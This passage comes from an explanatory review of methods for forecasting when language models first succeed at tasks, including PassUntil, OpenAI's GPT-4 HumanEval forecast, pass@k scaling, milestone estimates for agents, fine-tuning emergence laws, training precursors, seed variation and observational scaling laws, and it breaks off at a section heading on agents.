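Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model must infer an unusual rule from four examples. In one task, the correct way to rewrite 2015-10-22 is !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight tasks, the plot of ln(−ln PU) against ln N bent downwards instead of following a straight line, so the pass rate rose faster than the law predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On those tasks, a line fitted to the smaller models would underestimate the pass rates of larger ones.

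According to the main text, the other three tasks lacked one or two data points because the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 attempts. The appendix describes only two of these tasks this way. It reports that larger models tended to do worse on the third, a variant of two-digit arithmetic.

One popular explanation for sudden improvement is that a task has many steps and all of them must go right. Under Hu and colleagues' law, this would have the opposite effect. If step i succeeds with probability exp(−cᵢN^(−aᵢ)), the whole task has

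−ln PU = c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂) + …

As N grows, the fast-falling terms become negligible and the slowest-falling term dominates the sum. The step that improves most slowly therefore limits the pass rate, and progress slows relative to a straight line.

Their own hypothesis is that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same problem, and that the best one determines the pass rate. −ln PU is then the smallest of the mechanisms' terms instead of their sum. In an invented example, one mechanism's term is 9N^(−0.1) and the other's is 30N^(−0.5), where N is model size relative to the smallest model. In the smallest model, the first mechanism succeeds 0.012% of the time and the second about once in 10 trillion attempts. A model ten times larger still relies on the first, with a pass rate of 0.08%. A forecaster who draws a line through these two results will predict 1.1% for a model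 1,000 times larger than the smallest. But at that size the second mechanism succeeds 39% of the time, and counting successes in the two small models would have given almost no sign of it.

A curve with two mechanisms fit the measured results better than a straight line. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the curve has four adjustable numbers to the line's two, and Hu and colleagues fitted the curve to results they had already seen. They call their check of the hypothesis superficial, and they made no forecasts for these tasks.

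### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

A few months earlier, OpenAI had reported a much longer extrapolation with nearly the same formula. For a group P of HumanEval problems, it assumed that

−E_P[ln p(C)] = αC^(−k).

Here p(C) is the pass rate on a problem for a model trained with compute C, E_P is the average over the group, and α and k are positive constants. The report describes the fitted models as using "at most 1,000× less compute" than GPT-4 in one place, and no more than a thousandth of its compute in another. OpenAI probably meant the second, which is clearer. If so, OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of at least 1,000, compared with 2.5 for Hu and colleagues.

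OpenAI based these registered predictions only on information from before GPT-4's training began. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report plots the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It describes the other five predictions as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The report doesn't give numerical errors for any group, so outsiders can't score the forecast as described in the previous section.

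The formula also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which isn't the same as the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem every time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of only 10%. An accurate forecast of the average logarithm therefore doesn't directly show how many problems the model will solve.

The fitted models had already solved all the included problems, so OpenAI was forecasting higher scores, not first successes. OpenAI suspected the power law holds for all of HumanEval, but the omitted problems would have been the hardest test of this.

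OpenAI also found performance hard to predict on Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI notes that performance on a single HumanEval problem can also occasionally get worse with scale. A power law of this kind can only rise, so it can't represent either pattern.

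### How far ahead the forecasts work

A public test with a full cutoff sweep came from Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Their forecasts were for pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over the problems. The law adds a constant to OpenAI's version:

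−ln(pass@k) = E + A·C^(−α),

with separate values of E, A and α for each k. The held-out model was the largest Pythia, which had used about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP.

On GSM8K, forecasts of pass@1 and pass@100 became reliable only when the fit set included models within about two orders of magnitude of the held-out one. The error then levelled off at around 10% of −ln(pass@k). An error of that size turns a true pass rate of 2% into a forecast of about 1.4% or 3.0%. Forecasts of pass@10,000 needed models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and their relative error stayed higher. This may matter less because −ln(pass@k) is close to zero when a model solves nearly every problem. If the true pass@10,000 is 95%, a 100% error would still give a forecast of at least 90%.

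Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability a model assigns to reference solutions. The constants in this version hardly changed even when the strongest fitted model had about 100,000 times less compute than the held-out one. But its forecasts were no better overall than those based on compute, so stable constants alone don't show that a method predicts well.

The fitted value of E is another reason for caution. For single attempts on GSM8K it was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e⁻², or about 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on that benchmark, though it was trained very differently and its training data included some of the benchmark's practice problems. The 14% ceiling may reflect how the Pythia models were built, or it may result from fitting a flexible curve to weak models.

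OpenAI's extrapolation was at least ten times longer than the range in which the Pythia forecasts worked. The difference may come from the choice of problems, since OpenAI kept only those with measurable pass rates, or from the models, since many of the Pythia results came from unfinished training runs. Only a longer public test with consistently trained models could separate these explanations. No one appears to have published a repeat of the PassUntil test on much larger models, and the 2026 work on repeated sampling mostly concerns how often a single model succeeds when it gets more attempts.

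### More attempts by the same model

In that kind of forecast, the pass rates stay fixed and only the number of attempts changes. For one problem with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

so the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Across a whole benchmark, the share of unsolved problems often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to a small number of problems with minute pass rates, which stay unsolved long after the others. If the density of problems near p = 0 is Bp^(b−1), the unsolved share after many attempts is approximately

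∫ (1 − p)^k Bp^(b−1) dp ≈ BΓ(b)k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

Forecasting pass@k for large k is difficult because the problems that matter most have no successes in a small sample. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by assuming that pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and by spending more attempts on the problems with the fewest successes. To test the method, they took public records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, fitted the distribution to a small part of the data, and predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from the usual straight line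 on logarithmic axes, which sometimes gave pass rates above 100%.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that such forecasts depend on the assumed distribution. When evaluators pool the results of n attempts per problem, the data determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many problems the benchmark contains. Suppose that 20% of problems remain unsolved after 16 attempts. If the model can never solve those problems, 20% will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but if every problem has the same pass rate of about 10%, practically none will. Knowing how many successes each problem had narrows the range of possible pass@k values beyond k = n, but usually not to a single value.

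Singh and Singh took four sets of results from one of the collections that Kazdan and colleagues had used, and calculated which failure rates at k = 1,000 were compatible with the results of 16 attempts per problem. Depending on the set, the highest compatible rate was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. On GSM8K, all the failures remaining at k = 1,000 came from one problem with a pass rate of 13 in 10,000, while the model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A beta distribution underestimated the GSM8K failure rate by a factor of at least 85, under one way of treating small counts. It somewhat overestimated the failure rates on the other three sets.

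Finding the hard problems also takes a lot of compute. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) point out that sampling each problem until it is solved can use up most of a sampling budget on a few problems. They prove that making one attempt at each unsolved problem in turn solves more problems with the same budget, and they use the resulting record of attempts to estimate the exponent of the power law. A similar schedule might let PassUntil use fewer samples, but a forecaster would still need a rule that connects one model's pass rates to the next model's.

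A weak model given many attempts at each task can solve about the same share of tasks as a stronger model solves on average in one attempt, but its results don't show which tasks the stronger model will solve. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computer tasks done by typing commands. Tmax-9B, a small model, solved 61.8% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, solved 62.3% on average with one attempt per task.

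On individual tasks, the small models' counts were less informative. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved one task in 1 of 32 attempts and a second task in none. GLM-5.2 solved them in 29 and 26 of 32 attempts, respectively. Zero successes in 32 attempts is consistent with any pass rate up to about 9%, and that result alone can't distinguish the second task from one that GLM-5.2 would also fail. Qwen3.5-9B's own estimate didn't help either, because before starting the second task it estimated its chance of success at 88%.

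### Milestones and expert hints

A single attempt may take an agent many actions, so running 100,000 attempts is rarely practical. In a 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities, Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate success rates from fewer attempts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both with measured pass rates.

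The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, measure how often it completes that step, and multiply these success rates. If each of four steps has a 10% success rate, the estimate for the whole task is 1 in 10,000. Seeing one success on the whole task would take about 10,000 attempts on average, compared with about ten for each step.

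In the other method, the model generates several possible next actions at each point in the task, and a program ranks them by the probability the model gave them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems useful. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimated pass rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so picking the first action divides it by 2 and picking the third divides it by 12. The idea is that an agent needing more help is less likely to succeed alone.

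Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks with strongly sequential steps, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, mainly with GPT-4o. When a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in order, the measured pass rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because agents sometimes reached the answer by a route the milestones didn't describe. This bias would probably be worse on open-ended tasks, such as fixing a large program, where an agent can do the work in many orders.

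The expert method did worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and had little correlation with the measured rates. The formula makes low estimates almost unavoidable, because each step halves the estimate even when the model's first choice is good. An agent certain to complete a ten-step task would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024.

Milestone estimates can be wrong even when there is only one route through a task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an agent that passes every milestone in a run if some hidden condition holds and fails every milestone if it doesn't. If the condition holds in 10% of runs, each of two milestones has a measured success rate of 10% from a fresh start. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the true rate for the whole task is 10%. Starting the second milestone from runs that passed the first would avoid this error, but starting it from a human-written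 solution would not.

The opposite error is also possible. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 354 mathematics problems that a stronger model had divided into milestones. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone separately at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given a list of the steps and their answers. Removing suspected grading errors lowered the share to 24–37%. These shares are not typical of mathematics in general, because Wang and colleagues had selected problems on which one of the models showed a similar gap. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem when given both answers. The final step, in which the agent combines its earlier results, therefore needs its own test.

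All of these estimates are for the agent that evaluators already have. To forecast a stronger agent, they would have to predict how the success rate on each milestone will change and then multiply the predictions. Small errors in these predictions would compound. If the forecast for each of four milestones is 30% too low, the forecast for the whole task is 76% too low. Højmark and colleagues did not test forecasts of this kind. Their tasks also had pass rates that 100 attempts could measure, so their results don't show how the method performs at the very low rates it was designed for.

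## Can the first success be predicted when every fitted model fails?

When weak models fail a task however many times they try, a forecaster needs evidence other than their scores. Snell and colleagues obtained such evidence by training weak models on the task itself. More recently, researchers have looked for early signs inside a model while it trains, and have also found that models trained the same way can gain an ability at quite different times.

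### Fine-tuning weak models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A model that scores at chance when prompted with a few worked examples may beat chance after fine-tuning on a few hundred. Snell and colleagues plotted accuracy against pretraining loss for prompted and fine-tuned models. As loss fell, both curves stayed flat and then rose, but the curve for fine-tuned models began to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task once fine-tuned. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began in even weaker models.

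They described each plot with a hinge-shaped curve:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor accuracy, and A is the slope once accuracy starts to rise. E is the elbow, the loss at which the flat part meets the slope, and serves as the emergence point. A smooth curve might fit the rise better, but a hinge gives a definite point to predict.

A second formula, the emergence law, describes how the elbow moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

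E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

Snell and colleagues replaced E in the hinge with this formula and fitted all the constants together to the scores of the fine-tuned models. They then set D to the number of examples in the prompt, five to seven, treating prompting with that many examples as equivalent to fine-tuning on them. The formula then gives the loss at which a prompted model should start to succeed.

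With invented constants (k = 0.01, a = 2 and C = 1.8) and natural logarithms, the law gives an elbow at a loss of 2.53 nats after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2.19 nats after fine-tuning on 500, and 1.83 nats for a prompt with five examples. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.0 nats could observe the first two elbows, even though all of the forecaster's models would still fail when prompted.

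The method needs models of many different strengths, but not many training runs. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, both before and after fine-tuning. Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) can therefore stand in for weaker and stronger models.

### The test on larger models

The backtest used OpenLLaMA V1, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It used six to nine checkpoints of the 3B model for fitting and held out the 7B and 13B models. The four benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

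When prompted, the 3B checkpoints scored at or barely above chance. Three of them turned out to be slightly past the elbow on GSM8K, but they scored below 3%, compared with 2.6% for always giving the most common answer in the training set. Snell and colleagues located the true elbow by fitting a hinge to the prompted scores of all three model sizes, and counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of that elbow. When the fit included every 3B checkpoint, all four forecasts succeeded.

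| Benchmark | Predicted elbow (nats) | 90% interval | True elbow | Longest successful distance ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

The point forecasts look better than the intervals. Two of the four 90% intervals missed the true elbow, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the intervals were reliable and the four tests independent. Intervals calculated a second way missed on the same two benchmarks. On CoLA, the ability appeared in weaker models than the interval allowed, which for a dangerous ability would be worse than the opposite error. The GSM8K forecast lies just outside its interval because the two come from different calculations.

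A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also more generous than it sounds. Snell and colleagues read the losses of Meta's LLaMA 2 models from a published graph, and the 13B and 34B models differ by 0.1 nats. Both trained on the same amount of data, so this gap corresponds to a factor of about 2.6 in training compute. If OpenLLaMA is similar, someone who guessed that the elbow lay just beyond the strongest fitted model might have passed on CommonsenseQA and CoLA. Snell and colleagues compared versions of their law with each other but not with such a guess, so it's hard to tell how much the fine-tuning added on those two benchmarks, though the evidence that it helped is stronger for MMLU.

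### Where the forecasts break down

The distances in the table come from a cutoff sweep, in which Snell and colleagues dropped the latest 3B checkpoints one by one and refitted the law each time. On GSM8K, the forecast passed with up to two checkpoints dropped, failed narrowly with three (an error of 0.110 nats), and passed again with four. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to noise and count the earliest success, which gives a distance of 3.9. If a distance counted only when every shorter one had also passed, the strongest checkpoint in the fit would have three times as much training, and the GSM8K distance would fall to about 1.3.

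On the other benchmarks, the forecast error rose abruptly. On CommonsenseQA, dropping a single checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On MMLU, the error was 0.076 with two checkpoints dropped, 0.664 with three and 2.308 with four. An error of 2.308 puts the elbow either above 4 nats, where a model has barely begun to learn, or below zero, which is impossible for a loss.

The third of those MMLU forecasts is in some ways more worrying than the fourth, because its value isn't absurd and a forecaster without access to stronger models would have had no way to know it was far off. Its interval made it look fairly confident, but about 95% of the simulated elbows behind that interval were off by at least 0.5 nats.

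The forecasts also depended on which examples were used for fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples for each amount of data. On CommonsenseQA, the law had an error of 1.557 nats when fitted to one set of samples and 0.035 when fitted to the other. The smallest samples mattered most on some tasks, since they are closest to the handful of examples in a prompt. Without the two smallest, the error on CoLA rose from 0.064 to 0.634.

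At best, the law gave useful forecasts at about four times the compute of the strongest fitted model. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered a far larger gap in compute, 1,000-fold, but the models it was fitted on had pass rates above zero. No one appears to have published the same backtest of the law on another family of models.

### A forecast nobody could check

Larger models had already solved all four benchmarks, so Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems closer to the limit of what models could do. They used LLaMA 2. The 7B and 13B models solved 0.04% of the problems on their first attempt, and the 70B model solved 0.16%. They used the law to predict that the elbow would come about 0.15 nats beyond the 70B model, and estimated that reaching it would take a model with about 325 billion parameters trained on the same amount of data.

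The 90% range ran from about 250 to 500 billion parameters, or from 225 to 830 billion by the second way of calculating it. Neither range includes uncertainty about the conversion from loss to parameters, which uses a curve with three constants fitted to four models. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data, which Meta has not published. The experiment found that fine-tuning moves the elbow on a harder task and with larger models, but it did not test whether the forecast of 325 billion was right.

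Many tasks that matter for safety lack the thousands of solved problems that APPS provides. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions. The smallest useful samples in the backtest often contained a few hundred examples, so for a task such as a long cyberattack, somebody would first have to produce hundreds of worked solutions. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many different skills.

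No one knows exactly why fine-tuning shifts the elbow. It could speed up a change that more pretraining would also produce, or it could bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't use. In the experiments on MMLU, changing very few parameters was enough to move the elbow, while tuning only the prompt barely moved it. If fine-tuning sometimes teaches a shortcut that pretraining never would, the law could predict a success that doesn't happen.

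### When the next model has practised the task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) provide the best outside support for the shift in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They fine-tuned 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on large collections of multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. Many older models jumped from chance performance to well above it, and the emergence point moved to smaller models as training on the task increased. This shows that the shift also occurs in models other than OpenLLaMA, though they did not backtest the emergence law.

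The same experiment shows a problem for forecasts. Before fine-tuning, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same training compute. After all the models were fine-tuned in the same way, the gap shrank to about half a point. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models' advantage came mostly from more practice at this kind of task, since developers had begun to put instructions and question-and-answer text into pretraining.

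An emergence law fitted to older models predicts when a model with equally little practice will succeed. If the next developer adds practice material, the first success will come at a higher loss than the law predicts, and the forecast will be too late. A forecaster could raise D to allow for this, but people outside the developer rarely know by how much.

### Opposite trends below the floor

Models that answer at chance can also provide useful information without fine-tuning. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured the probability that models gave to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and sorted the questions by difficulty. As models got larger, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so average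 performance stayed flat until both were rising.

One hard question asked where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models favoured the option that would be right without the word "doesn't". A somewhat better model may make this mistake more often, because it has learned the fact but not yet how to handle the negation.

Wu and Lo fitted separate polynomials to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the emergence point. They extended both curves to stronger models, averaged them, and converted the result into accuracy. They report that this captured the sharp rise on MMLU, an arithmetic task and a set of questions in Persian. However, they located the emergence point by eye on a plot that included the stronger models, so they knew that the rise began just where their fit set ended. A forecaster without that plot couldn't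 be sure that performance on the easy questions was about to turn upwards, and a polynomial can bend sharply in either direction beyond the data it was fitted to.

### Warning signs during training

A developer who has already started a large training run might settle for a few weeks' notice that an ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested such warnings for a simple ability called induction. If a text contains "A B" and A appears again later, a model capable of induction predicts B. In the usual mechanism, one part of the model (a "previous-token head") records which token came before each position, and a second part uses that record to find what followed A last time. The previous-token head tends to form first, so it could serve as an early warning.

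Howe trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. All 30 learned induction, taking between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training up to that point, and models in which it appeared early also learned induction early (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

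Howe calibrated a forecast interval on half of the models. The interval was about 300 steps wide and contained the true time for all 15 of the other models. Without the precursor, a single interval that covered all 30 models would have had to be 1,750 steps wide.

Howe then finalized the rule and recorded it in a public code repository before training new models. The intervals were right for all 10 wider models and for 9 of the 10 models trained on a different artificial language. These were registered predictions, though Howe kept the records himself instead of using an outside registry.

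The rule failed in further tests. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the precursor appeared. This was right for all five new models, but it was an easier test because the new interval is wide. If the precursor appears at step 5,500, the interval spans nearly 1,400 steps.

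A warning rule also has to be tested for false alarms, because a rule that always gave a warning would never miss an ability. Howe created models that couldn't learn induction, either by removing all repetition from their data or by giving them only one layer, and the precursor rule gave no false alarms on them. In another language, where knowing the previous token was useful for its own sake, the precursor appeared in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early trace of copying behaviour at the same time as the precursor.

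This result falls far short of predicting the first time any model succeeds at a task. To learn the usual gap, Howe needed complete training runs in which induction had already formed. A developer waiting for an ability that no model has had would have no such runs, and for most dangerous abilities nobody knows the precursor. Howe acknowledges both problems. The method is suited to predicting when an ability already seen in small models will appear in a particular new run.

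The order in which models learn skills could be a more general precursor. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models from four families. Models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, and usually learned a combined task (such as forming an "-ing" word and putting it in capitals) after its components. If a model can do all the components of a task but not the combined task, that is a reason to expect it to learn the combined task soon.

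Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change over training, using the model's internal activity on that task and on others. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. But they measured that activity only on prompts that the model had answered correctly, and they left out tasks whose scores hardly changed, most of which stayed at zero. These choices make sense for studying how models learn, but they mean that the method can't be used on a task that every available model fails.

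### The same training, different results

The points at which Howe's 30 models learned induction differed by less than a third, but other abilities depend much more on luck. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. One test was to complete a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models learned this at widely different points in training, and others with the same size and settings never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

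The probability of the correct answer typically jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Copying these patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. The patterns explain the ability, but they appeared at about the same time as it did, so they are of little use for predicting it.

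Each of these tests used a single prompt, which exaggerates the role of chance compared with a benchmark of thousands of questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) analysed the same 50 training runs and found that average benchmark scores were very similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, so models with the same average often got different questions right. On the four hardest benchmarks, every model scored at chance, so differences between seeds would not have shown.

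Chance can affect scores on whole benchmarks near the emergence point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, separating models that had learned a general method from those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump, a steady climb or even a decline, depending on the random seeds.

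Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, randomised some of the final parameters, and trained each model again 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU-style questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's runs split into a cluster near 0% on MMLU and another at 25% or above, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model always reached about 25% or more. Guessing scores 25%, so "success" here often meant only learning to reply with one of the four options. The split remained when they measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule did not create it.

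In the same runs, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster. No formula based on loss alone can distinguish two runs that reach nearly the same loss but end up in different performance clusters. This is a problem for the emergence law, which treats loss as enough to determine whether a model has an ability. Snell and colleagues did find that three sizes of OpenLLaMA shared an elbow, which suggests that luck played a small part on their benchmarks, but they had only one run of each size.

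### What chance does to a forecast

As an invented example, suppose that models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of gaining some ability, and that a developer trains one of each. The chance that the first success comes at the smallest size is 10%, at the second 27%, at the third 38% and at the largest 23%. In the remaining 2.5% of cases, all four models fail. Even a forecaster who knew the true chances would pick the right size less than half the time. If each model used ten times the compute of the one before, a forecast of the compute needed could be off by a factor of ten through chance alone.

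A forecast of a first success should give a probability for each model size rather than a single emergence point. Scoring such a forecast takes many runs or many tasks, because when one held-out model succeeds, a 90% forecast scores only 0.4 nats better than a 60% forecast. Published backtests of large models nearly always have one run per size, so a method's near miss, or even its exact predictions on four benchmarks, may be due to chance.

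Seed variation also weakens the evidence from failures, however many attempts each model gets. If ten models trained with different seeds all lack an ability, the chance that the next one trained the same way will have it could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

Policymakers usually care about the first success by any developer, and luck makes that come sooner than success by a typical model. If five companies each train a model with an independent 10% chance of gaining a dangerous ability, there is a 41% chance that at least one model will have it. A forecast for the typical model would still predict failure.

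## Do laws fitted across many public models predict stronger ones?

When developers train only one model of each size, chance differences between runs can hide the trend, and most model families have only three to five sizes. Fitting across public models provides many more data points. But some developers get much more out of the same training compute than others, so compute is a poor common scale. Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a measure of what each model can already do. They call the resulting formulas observational scaling laws because the formulas are fitted to existing models instead of newly trained ones.

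### From ordinary benchmarks to harder tasks

The method starts from a table of models and their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills. They calculated the table's principal components, the same kind of weighted combinations that Pimpale and colleagues used. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%, so three numbers per model summarise almost the whole table.

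These numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, are the model's capability scores. A logistic curve connects them to p, the accuracy on a target task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

The forecaster estimates α and the three weights from the fit set, then computes a held-out model's capability scores from its ordinary benchmark results and puts them into the formula.

Within a model family, the capability scores rise roughly linearly with the log of training compute. The fit was close for the first score (R² above 0.9) and looser for the others. Ruan and colleagues could therefore express any model's strength as the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it. Phi-2, for example, reaches a higher capability than Llama-2 would with the same compute, so its Llama-2-equivalent compute is higher than what its developers used.

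The forecast uses the held-out model's own benchmark scores as inputs. To predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, Ruan and colleagues used its scores of 86% on MMLU and 87% on HumanEval, compared with 70% and 77% for GPT-3.5. Someone therefore has to train the model and run the easier tests before making the forecast. The method can spare evaluators from running a hard test, or help them decide which hard tests to run first. Developers can't use it to predict what an untrained model will do unless someone also forecasts that model's scores on the easier tests.

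The method also needs some successes in the fit set. If every fitted model scores zero on the target task, many different weights fit equally well, even with 47 models instead of three.

### Tasks once called emergent

The main test used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two language tasks, Ruan and colleagues used their default split at Llama-2 7B's training compute, fitting on 47 models and holding out 30. Llama-3 70B, the held-out model with the most training compute, used 75 times as much as Llama-2 7B.

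For arithmetic, they used a quarter of that cutoff to keep the test from being trivial, and they also removed GSM8K from the inputs.

The predictions followed the rise in accuracy on all four tasks, with much smaller errors than predictions from compute. The table uses the formulas that Ruan and colleagues published to show how hard the forecasts were. For each formula, it gives the predicted accuracy of a model exactly at the cutoff and the Llama-2-equivalent compute at which predicted accuracy reaches 50%.

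| Task | Cutoff (FLOP) | Predicted accuracy at the cutoff | Compute for 50% accuracy (FLOP) | Ratio to the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Persian | 8.4 × 10²² | 2% | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 51 |
| Unscrambling words | 8.4 × 10²² | 9% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 14 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10²² | 18% | 1.0 × 10²³ | 4.8 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10²² | 16% | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.0 |

On three of the tasks, scores were already well above the floor at the cutoff, so the formula was predicting scores that had already begun to rise. Even on subtraction, with the lower cutoff, it had to extrapolate to only twice the compute to reach 50%.

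The Persian task comes closest to predicting a first success. Very few of the fitted models scored above chance, yet the prediction still held across a large gap between them and the stronger models. This is the most impressive of the four results, but it is a single task, and most of the information about where the curve would rise came from the few models above chance. Ruan and colleagues note that confidence intervals can widen when so few models score above chance.

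The ratio of 51 also makes the test look harder than it was, because splitting models by compute doesn't neatly separate weak models from strong ones. Phi-2, trained partly on synthetic text, was in the fit set for the language tasks because it used only 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. It still outscored Llama-2 70B, which was in the held-out set, on at least one benchmark (49% to 30% on HumanEval).

Splitting by accuracy on the target task removes such models from the fit set. Ruan and colleagues ran cutoff sweeps on all four tasks with both kinds of split. In seven of the eight sweeps, predictions from three capability scores had a much lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size. This is good evidence that ordinary benchmark scores are more informative than compute when the models come from many developers.

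A formula can predict well and still rest on fragile correlations. The one for three-digit subtraction gives a large weight to XWinograd, a test of pronoun understanding in several languages. Each extra percentage point on XWinograd raises the predicted odds of a correct subtraction by about 40%, while an extra point on Winogrande, a similar test in English, *lowers* them by about 8%. These weights reflect which scores happened to correlate among the fitted models. If a developer added more multilingual text to the training data, the XWinograd score could rise without any improvement in subtraction, and the forecast would be too high.

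The opposite problem arises when none of the ordinary benchmarks covers the skill a task needs. Ruan and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the predicted curve didn't match the actual trend on an additional task, transliterating text into the phonetic alphabet.

### Agents and later models

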